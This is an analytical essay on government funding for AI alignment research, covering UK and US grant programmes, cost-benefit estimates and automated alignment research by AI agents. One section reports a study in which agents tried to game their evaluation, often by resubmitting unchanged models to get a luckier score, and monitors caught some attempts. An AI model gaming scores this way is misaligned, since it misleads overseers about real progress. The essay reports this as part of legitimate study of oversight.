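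The advisory board raises a similar question about conflicts of interest. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero won one of the 60 grants, and a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Neither announcement describes the board's role in choosing projects. The field is so small that a board without such connections would exclude many of the best-qualified people. The usual remedy is to publish which members withdrew from which decisions.

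If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. At that average, UK AISI could have funded the other 41 shortlisted projects for about £18 million more. Reviewers had doubts about those 41 projects, but all of them had already passed the harder of the two stages.

The fund normally pays each month in arrears, after the researchers report on their milestones. This is a minor nuisance for a university, but a three-person nonprofit with a £600,000 grant over two years spends £25,000 a month and needs at least one or two months' spending in the bank before it can start. UK AISI can pay in advance in exceptional cases. Milestones protect public money from teams that do nothing, but they also discourage teams from following unexpected results like the one that led Bell Labs to the transistor.

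### The second round

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the British government both said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By mid-August, however, the institute had posted a notice on the project's website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. It still expected to run other academic grant programmes.

UK AISI gave no reason in the notice. By then, Geoffrey Irving and other members of the team that ran the Alignment Project had left to found Resolution. They knew the research agenda well enough to sponsor applicants and advise winners, so their departure would have made a second round difficult even with money available. It may also have left some of the first 60 projects with less help than UK AISI had offered.

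Resolution reports that Coefficient Giving confirmed a grant of up to $160 million six weeks after their first conversation. The Alignment Project announced its winners nearly seven months after its launch, about three months later than UK AISI had planned to make its decisions. The project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, so the private grant, at its maximum, is more than four times the total of the coalition's 60 grants.

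The comparison is a little unfair to the government. Coefficient Giving assessed one organisation whose leaders' work was already well known, and it did not have to give strangers an equal chance. The open competition was slower because reviewers had to read 800 applications, but it also reached researchers whom a private donor would probably never have met.

The departures showed that the programme relied too heavily on a small team. It did so because UK AISI wanted its own experts to shape the proposals and support the research, which probably improved both. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, and a civil service will struggle to match that. A government could reduce the risk by fixing the dates and budgets of several rounds in advance and having a research council run the competition, with the specialists as advisers. The next round would then go ahead even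 if some of the specialists left.

Resolution will replace little of the funding that outsiders have lost. Most of its grant is for its own staff and computing, and a small part is for funding other alignment researchers and the field's shared infrastructure.

The British government has since promised UK AISI £120 million for testing AI systems, research and technical standards, more than four times the Alignment Project's total. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that the allocation is part of a plan published on 24 October. Most of the rest of the £415 million goes to biosecurity and defence against cyberattacks. The breakdown has no separate line for alignment grants, and "research" could mean work by the institute's own staff of more than 100 technical specialists. The plan is good evidence that Britain will keep testing AI models,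 but it doesn't yet show that outside alignment researchers will get another round of grants.

UK AISI's two other grant schemes are only partly a substitute, because both are mostly about misuse and resilience. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security, including cyberattacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The Systemic Safety programme chose 20 projects on how society can withstand AI failures in places such as hospitals, banks and power grids.

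The Challenge Fund does have one rule that an alignment programme should copy, which is to ask for research that would not happen without the grant. Public money adds something only when that is true. Any applicant can claim it, so a funder needs a way to check it. The funder could ask which other donors have already turned the project down, or look at whether a company is advertising jobs on the same problem.

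### Funding one thesis

ARIA took the opposite approach with Safeguarded AI, which has more than twice the Alignment Project's budget but backs a single thesis. Because one programme commissioned all the work, ARIA could ask for parts that fitted together, which is not possible with 60 separate grants. But a single change of direction, like ARIA's turn towards critical infrastructure, can also move the whole programme away from aligning AI models. ARIA also backs the Alignment Project, so for a time Britain had both a broad portfolio and a concentrated programme, which is a sensible combination provided that the broad portfolio continues.

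Canada takes part more cheaply by contributing to a joint fund. Its government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and the institute helped pay for the Alignment Project from the beginning. An Australian government institute joined the project in 2026. A smaller country that contributes this way gets a wide range of research without recruiting its own reviewers, but it loses the programme if the host country stops running it.

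### AI Forge

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, called for a research programme on three subjects. DARPA was to lead it, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models and develops voluntary standards. In January 2026 the organisers of the resulting programme, AI Forge, met eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. Together they agreed on 15 research challenges, five for each subject.

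DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, sets out these challenges. The first subject is interpretability. One challenge is to find out why an AI system failed after a long series of interactions, without looking inside the model. Another is to judge scientific work done by AI systems that know more than human experts. Researchers developed debate for this kind of problem. The second subject is AI control, which DARPA defines, in terms very close to alignment, as techniques for building systems that reliably carry out what people intend. The third is adversarial robustness, which means keeping a system working properly under attack, for instance when somebody tampers with its training data.

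Like Rosenblatt and Berg, DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. This argument is convincing for some of the challenges but less so for others. Banks and hospitals also want AI agents that attackers cannot take over, so a company that sells such agents has a commercial reason to work on the problem.

The choice of topics also limits how neglected the research can be. The companies helped write the list, so it probably leans towards problems they already recognise. An economist or a physicist with an unfamiliar theory of alignment would have to present it as an answer to one of the 15 challenges. However, the organisers will revise the list every six months, so an overlooked area could be added fairly soon.

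Some of AI Forge is closer to building better AI than to aligning it, so only part of it should count as alignment funding. One challenge is to make learning secure in military systems that keep learning while in use, on the premise that the benefits of such systems outweigh the risks. When NSF announced the programme, its assistant director Erwin Gianchandani predicted that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. Readers of AE Studio's original post had worried that a safety project might drift in this direction, but AI Forge's sponsors wanted more useful military AI from the start.

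DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the official request to universities, describes several awards each year of $750,000 to $3 million or higher, each lasting up to a year. The first round had a lower limit of $1.5 million for labour and overheads, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website. Computing is funded in addition, with no fixed limit per project, which is generous by academic standards.

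Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the competition. It collects a five-page summary from each university and passes the summaries to a Governing Council. The council invites some teams to a "Pitch Day", picks the winners, and watches them demonstrate their results at the end. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors. Eleven are military or intelligence bodies, and the other two are NSF and CAISI.

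The rules keep many alignment researchers from leading projects. Only American universities and military academies can lead, so an alignment nonprofit or a company such as AE Studio could take part only as a subcontractor or partner. The lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Each university may enter one proposal per round, and if it sends more, the reviewers read only the first valid one. At a large university, a researcher with an unusual idea therefore has to be chosen over colleagues with more conventional ones, or submit before they do.

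AI Forge does better on openness. Winners should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, so that anyone can use them, including companies that compete with each other.

A twelve-month award that ends in a demonstration suits engineers with a tool to build, but it suits theory badly. A team studying when debate rewards honesty might have only an incomplete proof to show after a year. Most universities also cannot hire a specialist for one year at short notice. DARPA seems aware of this hiring problem, since it asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days.

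DARPA received nearly 130 responses from universities in the three weeks it allowed. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, the first round had closed by late August 2026, when the programme's website still showed no active projects. DARPA's page mentioned no awards in late October, 15 months after the Action Plan. The organisers spent much of that time agreeing on the challenges and setting up the forum, so later rounds should be faster. They expect to hold one about every six months.

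### AICRAFT

DARPA also paid AE Studio to run a much smaller trial called AICRAFT. AE Studio thinks that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, and that ordinary machine-learning engineers, who are far more numerous, could do much of the testing. It planned to choose six researchers and give each a managed engineering team for a two-week pilot. Each researcher would receive $1,000 for about four hours of work in total, while the engineers would work more than 60 hours. AE Studio could then recommend promising pilots to DARPA for three more months of work.

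Applications closed on 27 March 2026. Each took about ten minutes and centred on a 500-word summary, and AE Studio particularly asked for risky ideas that no employer or donor would support. This is the cheapest form of staged funding, and it suits some questions very well. In two weeks, AE Studio's engineers could easily compare self-other overlap with ordinary fine-tuning, but they could not settle whether a theorem about ideal learners applies to frontier models. A failed pilot is also hard to interpret, because the idea may be wrong or the engineers may have needed more time.

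There seem to be no public results from the six pilots, and no public information on whether one of them won an extension. Vaiana later advertised a new government-funded programme at AE Studio. It also offers two-week sprints to six researchers, but their proposals must now address one of six open questions. The second programme suggests that someone in government liked the first, but it does not show that any of the ideas worked.

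AE Studio chose the proposals, did the engineering and recommended which pilots should get more money, some of which would pay for more of its own engineering. It also told applicants that a successful trial could lead to large-scale government investment in alignment. Because both AE Studio's further work and that investment could depend on good results, DARPA should have somebody else judge the pilots and should publish all six results, including the failures. One prospective applicant asked who would own the code and data, which other researchers would need to check the engineers' findings.

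### The dispute over military money

The call for AICRAFT applications started an argument about whether alignment researchers should work for the military. One reader, who strongly opposes war, objected that armed forces are the worst possible partners because they want AI that is dangerous by design. In this reader's view, aligning a weapon with its commander only makes it a better weapon, and an AI system also needs firm principles of its own, such as respect for peace and the law. The reader added that American military action in Iran and Venezuela made the timing especially bad.

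Defenders of the programme replied that AICRAFT belongs to the Pentagon's category for basic science, the same kind of work that NSF funds, and not to its categories for applications. They also argued that the military will build AI whether or not alignment researchers help, and that if researchers refuse, it will build the same systems with worse safeguards. One defender added that telling an AI system to value peace is a wish and not a technical method.

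The first answer describes the research correctly but gives little information about its use. When Vaiana shared *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* with alignment researchers, the accompanying note described the programme as a welcome step towards getting alignment research into government and military applications. People who object to those applications are right that the programme aims for them.

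The second answer is stronger, but it assumes that better alignment would not change how much the military uses AI. It might, because a general who cannot trust an autonomous system has a reason to keep it out of combat, and reliable alignment would remove that reason. Whether the research reduces harm then depends on whether accidents with unreliable systems that armies deploy anyway are a greater danger than deliberate use of reliable ones they would otherwise have held back. Neither side offered evidence on this. An accident with a very capable system that nobody can control would threaten everyone, including people who had refused to help, but for a drone the critic's worry seems at least as serious.

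Researchers can accept parts of both positions. General work on whether a model is deceiving its users helps civilians as much as soldiers, especially if the results are free to all, while work on a particular weapon does not. The objection would also matter less if the United States offered comparable money through a civilian agency, as it did in 2023, when NSF opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. CAISI is also a civilian body, but it is small. For fiscal 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. That sum would cover the labour and overheads of about six AI Forge projects at the first round's limit.

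### The programmes compared

A two-week pilot, a grant of a few hundred thousand pounds, an award of $1.5 million and a new institute are not connected at present, although they could be four stages of one funding system. A British mathematician who did well in the Alignment Project could not lead an AI Forge project, and an independent American researcher whose AICRAFT pilot succeeded would have to find a university willing to make that idea its only entry. The table compares the three programmes with Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution.

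| | Alignment Project | AI Forge | AICRAFT | Grant to Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 60 projects in many disciplines | 15 challenges in three subjects | Six ideas on any approach | Several agendas in one organisation |
| Who decides | Expert reviewers and a board; funders may also score | A Governing Council | AE Studio, with DARPA deciding on extensions | Coefficient Giving |
| Size | £50,000 to £1 million | $750,000 to $3 million or higher; capped at $1.5 million in the first round | Two weeks of engineering and $1,000 | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions |
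| Speed | Nearly seven months from launch to announcement | No awards announced by late October 2026, nearly five months after launch | Decisions planned within about a month of the deadline | Six weeks |
| Openness to applicants | Universities, nonprofits and companies worldwide | American universities, one proposal each | Individuals who can sign a contract with AE Studio | Direct talks with one organisation |
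| Continuity | Second round promised, then unlikely in 2026 | New round about every six months | Possible three-month extension; a similar programme followed | Resolution plans to raise more from several funders |

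## What the money could be expected to achieve

AE Studio wrote that funding neglected alignment research could be among the government's "highest-EV" (expected value) actions. Checking that requires multiplying the number of people at risk by the value of a life and by the reduction in risk from the funding, then subtracting the cost. The population and the official value of a life are easy to look up, and the government chooses the cost, but nobody has measured how much the funding would reduce the risk.

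### The break-even point

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. This figure, the value of a statistical life, reflects what people pay for small reductions in danger. If a million people would each pay $10 to lower their chance of dying by one in a million, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The net benefit of a programme is

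*N* × *V* × Δ*p* − *C*

where *N* is the number of people at risk, *V* is the value of a life, Δ*p* is the cut in each person's chance of dying, and *C* is the cost.

A $10 billion programme for 340 million Americans breaks even when Δ*p* is 10 billion ÷ (340 million × 10 million), or about 3 in a million. At that point it costs $29 per person and prevents 1,000 deaths on average, although it would almost certainly prevent none and would have a tiny chance of saving everyone. If misaligned AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the programme has to remove only about one part in 3,400 of that risk to break even.

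This calculation ignores foreigners and people not yet born. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already requires governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They advise governments not to rely on a common longtermist argument that gives great weight to the distant future, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

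However, research that passes break-even may still be worth much less than the alternatives. Suppose $10 billion of research would cut the risk by 10 in a million, which is worth $34 billion. If spending $1 billion on inspecting AI companies would cut the risk by 30 in a million, the inspections would be worth $102 billion. The research would still be worth funding, but it would not be among the best uses of money or of lawmakers' time. AE Studio's claim is about how the research ranks against other options, so supporting it requires estimates for those options too.

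### Jones's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much spending would be best, not just whether a given sum breaks even. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and protection for ten years. At the end of that time, AI either kills everyone or does not. The chance that it does can be written as

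δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^*G*]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove. *G* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year of GDP would eliminate.

In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1 per cent, φ and ξ are both one half, and a life is worth $10 million. Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

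| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year of GDP would eliminate a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people, equal in number to those alive now, also count | 29.5% |

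Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was too small or the money too ineffective. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the country should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and suggested that a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, could pay for safety research.

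The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's inputs. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per American. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The formula appears to measure the cost as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of income, which makes the benefit look about ten times too large. With matching units, the first dollar spent would yield about 40 cents in benefits, and the best amount to spend in the baseline case would be zero. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are unreliable too.

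A modest programme could still be worthwhile, because the result depends on a guess about how effective the spending would be. Jones assumes that halving the removable risk would take a full year of GDP, about $31 trillion. At that rate, $10 billion would cut the risk by about 1 in a million, a third of the reduction needed to break even. But alignment researchers could never spend $31 trillion, and their first few billion would probably achieve far more per dollar than that rate implies.

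Jones's simpler calculation still holds. Removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for a decade would cost each person about $8,500, so it would be worthwhile if it removed about a twelfth of that risk. The money could go to anything that makes AI less dangerous, including defences against viruses designed with AI, so even this calculation does not give a budget for alignment research.

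### Measured returns to public research

Economists have found encouraging effects of public research on productivity. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examined every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five US agencies, looking for changes that businesses had mostly not expected and that other economic events did not explain. When a rise in nondefence budgets increased the government's accumulated research by 1 per cent, business productivity rose by about 0.2 per cent, an effect that became clear only after 8 to 15 years.

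Part of that gain came from roads, schools and other public works that expanded at the same time. After removing their effect, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that a 1 per cent increase in the stock of nondefence research raises output by about 0.06 per cent. The government's stock of such research has averaged 3.9 per cent of GDP, so an extra dollar of research adds roughly 0.06 ÷ 0.039, or $1.50, to output each year. Their full estimates of this return range from 140 to 210 per cent.

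Clancy explains in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that such broad estimates are useful because the individual programmes that have been studied carefully may not be typical of public research. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* finds that the high returns broadly agree with earlier evidence on private and total research. It projects that fully funding the increases authorised in America's 2022 CHIPS and Science Act would raise productivity by 0.2 to 0.4 per cent after seven years or more.

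These studies are good evidence that governments can buy useful research, but they provide little evidence about alignment, because productivity statistics don't record disasters that were prevented. A delay of 8 to 15 years would also be too long if very capable AI is close. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no reliable effect of defence research on productivity, possibly because of secrecy or because the military spends more on developing products. AI Forge, the American programme with mostly military sponsors, avoids the secrecy problem by asking winners to publish their results openly.

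Because ordinary public research has high returns, alignment research would also have to do more than break even to be as good a use of public money. If ordinary research returns $5 over its lifetime for every dollar spent, $10 billion of alignment research would have to cut the risk by about 15 in a million to match it, five times the break-even figure.

### How much risk a dollar removes

The cut in risk is the product of four quantities:

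Δ*p* = *r* × *m* × *a* × *u*

Here *r* is the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone, and *m* is how much the programme would raise the chance of finding a working alignment method if all its money were additional. *a* is the share of the money that is additional, and *u* is the chance that developers use the method in time. The table shows the calculation for three invented cases of a $10 billion programme.

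| | Hopeful | Middling | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from misaligned AI (*r*) | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Rise in the chance of finding a method (*m*) | 2 points | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| Share of the money that is additional (*a*) | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that developers use the method (*u*) | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Cut in risk | 400 in a million | 25 in a million | 2 in a million |
| Value of that cut | $1.36 trillion | $85 billion | $7 billion |

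None of these cases is absurd. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. But the programme is worth 136 times its cost in the hopeful case and less than its cost in the poor one.

If the three cases are equally likely, the average value is about $480 billion, and more than 90% of it comes from the hopeful case. A supporter and a sceptic who disagree only about how likely that case is could therefore reach very different totals. Possible harm matters just as much, because an equally likely fourth case in which the programme raised the risk by 400 in a million would cancel the hopeful one.

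### Objections to a large budget

The alignment researcher John Wentworth would rather have no funding than public funding. Wentworth expects politicians, who don't understand the field, to hand out money for political reasons or to defer to whoever is recognised as an expert. If a government spent $100 billion a year, projects that were alignment research only in name would soon make up more than 90 per cent of the field. The people running them would train newcomers and review grants, and good researchers would struggle to find each other. Wentworth thinks cancer research has the same problem, but clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, and alignment has no such test.

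The budget in this example is more than fifty times what charities are likely to give in 2026, and the damage would depend on how fast the money arrived. Politicians also rarely choose research projects themselves; expert reviewers chose the Alignment Project's grants, for instance. One of Wentworth's critics pointed to France, where mathematicians have many secure public posts and have won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, compared with 15 for the much larger United States. Another reader answered that mathematicians can check each other's proofs, while a correct proof about alignment may have nothing to do with real AI systems. A government can therefore expand funding quickly where outsiders can check the results, but it should do so slowly in areas such as agent foundations, where they mostly cannot.

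Companies may also relabel ordinary product development as safety research. Rosenblatt had proposed grants and preferential contracts for companies with good alignment methods, and one reader asked him whether the government could tell the difference. Often it could not tell from an application, but it could test the finished method. Suppose a company's method makes a model more honest, but a slightly larger model without the method is just as honest. The company has shown only that its model became more capable. An agency could pay the last part of a grant only if the method improved safety by more than a general gain in ability would explain. This rule would wrongly deny payment for some theoretical work, so it suits grants to companies better than grants to mathematicians.

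Even honest alignment research can speed up AI development, as RLHF did by making chatbots useful enough to sell. Wentworth thinks this effect would make public funding harmful overall. Even a small acceleration could matter. If each extra year of preparation lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, losing a week raises it by about 19 in a million, which would cancel most of the benefit in the middling case.

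$10 billion is about five days of the $700 billion that leading American companies were projected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. If a tenth of the programme's work helped build stronger AI and was as useful per dollar as that spending, it would bring dangerous systems forward by about half a day. A single brilliant idea could speed up their arrival much more than its cost suggests, so some results need checking before publication. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, but only after reviewing whether a result could also help people build more dangerous systems.

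Public money might displace private money. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that, for research in general, companies spent slightly more on research after nondefence budgets rose, but charities may behave differently. If a government paid for Resolution's next five years, Coefficient Giving could move its money to biosecurity, where it would still do good but would not help alignment. The value of *a* would then be low. A public funder can limit this displacement by starting with projects that the large donors have turned down for lack of staff time.

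The most serious practical limit is the supply of researchers. At $500,000 a year per researcher, including support, $10 billion would employ 2,000 people for ten years, while Arb counted at most 73 working on alignment theory. According to *Industrializing a small field*, fellowships in AI safety turn away more than 95 per cent of qualified applicants because there are too few mentors. Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting experienced researchers who could have mentored them. More fellowships would therefore not help much without more mentors.

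### What AI agents can already do

The shortage of researchers will matter less if AI systems can do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and used the score to choose its next attempt. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

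For all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours developing a method for the same tests, and received ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after about six hours on average. They did no better when they started from a human idea.

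The comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the researchers could not. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. But an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, not counting the GPUs that train the models.

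In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The result is important because a developer would want today's AI to help align its successor. However, the test covers only the ten faults, and two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

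Chen and colleagues stress that their agents need a score to improve. An agent cannot fix a failure that nobody has noticed, or one so rare that tests miss it. The agents also sometimes cheated. Monitors caught 39 attempts out of 1,601, and in most of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

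### What they cannot yet judge

Choosing which research to do has proved much harder for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and *TASTE* estimates that another human expert would agree 77 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

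With so few pairs, a model's score could be off by about 10 points in either direction. A commenter on *TASTE* also calculated that the human judges had only about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that the models had little time to reason and could not search the web. The judges and the models might both do better with more resources.

Two other experiments also found weaknesses in AI agents' research judgment. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-led team gave agents six days, thousands of dollars and the research questions from two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. When their own reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. Two cases are a very small sample, and the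 reviewers knew that AI had written the papers.

The larger experiment, *IdeaTaste* (2026), had AI agents write more than 90,000 proposals using only literature published up to 2025, then compared them with the papers that scientists in the same fields published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the general directions but poor at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest marks to AI ideas that appeared in no human paper. Since the ideas that people had ignored were mostly worse, a funder cannot yet fill a portfolio with unusual ideas by asking AI for them.

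*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why weak judgment could be dangerous even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Developers would eventually use the agents' research to decide whether the next model is safe. Researchers can't settle that by releasing a dangerous model and watching what it does, so they must infer it from indirect evidence such as honesty tests. People judge such inferences badly, and an agent that learns from people's approval will tend to make the mistakes that people miss.

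Careful papers can also add up to a wrong conclusion if they all rely on the same false theory of how models behave, just as research agendas that share an assumption can all be wrong together. Copies of the same AI system are especially likely to share assumptions because they share their training. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents produce so much research that reviewers may have to hurry.

Their argument shows that more AI research does not make a decision safer unless people can check the research, and that debate and similar methods do not yet deal well with evidence that depends on shared assumptions. It does not show that automation will fail. Despite these problems, Resolution, led by Bowkis's co-author Geoffrey Irving, is relying heavily on automation.

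### What a government should buy

If AI makes experiments cheap but judgment stays expensive, public funding should shift from running experiments to paying people to decide what to measure and whether to believe the results. If a specialist earning $150 an hour spent one hour checking each of the 150 methods that the agents tried for a single fault, the work would cost $22,500, more than twenty times the cost of running the agents.

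Good tests are an obvious thing to fund, because every developer can use them and no company can easily charge for them. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) points out that AI companies already build many tests for research that makes models more capable, and urges the safety community to build more of its own. Once a reliable test exists, agents can do much of the work of improving the score, and researchers can spend their time on threats that nobody can measure yet. The most useful public tests would cover rare failures and failures that appear only after days of work, since companies can already measure common failures easily. Part of each test should stay secret so that agents cannot train on it.

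Governments should also pay for research on checking AI research, which few other funders seem to fund on any scale. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one group of people use AI to hide errors in a set of papers while another group, also with AI help, looks for them. They also suggest giving AI agents the notes from a finished project too recent for the agents to have learned about, and seeing whether they continue it as well as the original team did. These studies would need expert time and computing power but not new frontier models, so a university could run them.

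The supply of human judgment can grow too. *Industrializing a small field* names the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell among the senior scientists whom funders could recruit directly. They studied opponents who are willing to cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. Researchers now use that idea to design ways to verify what AI developers are doing, yet the post found no sign that any AI safety funder had offered the two money to continue. A government could pay a university to release such a person from teaching for three years and to hire several younger researchers for the new project. That would add mentors as well as researchers without taking anyone from an existing alignment team.

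Review panels could also use their experts better by having them talk through their disagreements. Researchers in the *TASTE* study agreed on only 53 per cent of comparisons before they talked. After they did so in pairs, agreement rose to 68 per cent among the judgments they felt sure about. Some had simply misread a proposal. A half-hour conversation between reviewers would cost very little compared with a £450,000 grant, although agreement does not guarantee that they are right.

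Prizes suit problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as proving a stated conjecture or finding a behaviour the organisers have hidden in a model. The government pays only for success, and the winner can be someone no grant committee has heard of. Prizes are a poor way to buy a new theory of what alignment means, because the judges would have to decide whether it is right. Prizes also favour people who can afford to work unpaid, so a funder could offer a small advance to anyone with a credible plan.

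Access to computing power is more useful now that agents can turn it directly into experiments. Resolution first set out to raise $100 million to $150 million, and wants at least ten times as much if it can show that automated research works, largely to pay for running AI models. The field can therefore absorb more money than its number of researchers would suggest, at least for problems where results can be scored reliably. A government could run a secure facility where small teams use frontier models that companies would not otherwise share with them. It should ration access by how well teams can check their results, since those that cannot would only add to the papers that others must review.

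A government could begin these purchases with a few hundred million dollars a year instead of committing $10 billion at the start. Each year, it could ask the same reviewers to judge a mix of old and new projects without knowing their dates. If the newest projects are clearly worse, the field has run out of good uses for the money, and the budget should stop growing until more experienced people enter the field. If they are just as good, the government can double the budget with some confidence.

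## Light-touch governance or binding rules

AE Studio expects AI companies to adopt new alignment methods mostly by choice, and it wants governance light enough not to slow the companies down. Others want laws that require adoption. Many people on both sides would fund the research, but they disagree about what companies should have to do before it is finished.

### The case for light rules

A safety law has to specify a method, a test or a limit, and researchers may soon find that the choice was wrong. If Congress had required RLHF in 2023, companies would have had a legal reason to perfect a method that probably would not work on systems far more capable than people. Researchers have already had to correct the main theorem on prover-estimator debate, and Congress would have taken longer to correct a law.

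Numerical limits go out of date too. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June 2026 proposal by Anthropic to regulate only large companies that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Anthropic wants to review the limit at least once a year, because developers will probably need less computing power over time to build a dangerous model.

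Audits would also take scarce experts away from research. Suppose five companies each need an audit every six months, and each audit takes 20 specialists three months. That would occupy 50 people full-time, and Arb estimated that 100 or more people work on capability evaluations worldwide. Compliance would also take a larger share of smaller companies' revenue. If it costs $50 million a year, that is 10 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.1 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. Most current proposals exempt companies with revenue below $500 million, but a challenger would still have to pay the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

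Binding rules could also narrow the American lead over China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. He also thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a lab trained two such models a year and lost a day of progress for every day of waiting, the rule would shorten that lead by four to six months a year. The real loss would be smaller, because the lab could continue with other work.

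Published research does not have this drawback. The best argument for putting research first is that developers can use it even in countries where American law does not apply. For example, a Chinese company can adopt a free alignment method even though it has no reason to follow American law.

AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that restrictions tend to grow. Developers everywhere know the main techniques, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open models (which anyone can download), then access to closed models, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. The newsletter also objects that such restrictions burden companies because of harm that criminals cause. That objection is reasonable for misuse but does not apply when a company's own AI agents cause the harm.

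### The case for binding rules

Suppose a method costs a company $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. The method is worth $1 billion a year to society. If the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, the method is worth $100 million a year to the company, so the company will not pay for it. Researchers can help by bringing the cost below $100 million a year. A government can help by making the company bear more of the damage or by fining it for not using the method.

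Competition makes the problem worse. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a field where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Anthropic's decision shows that a company will sometimes accept an alignment tax voluntarily, but one that keeps doing so alone may lose its place among the leaders.

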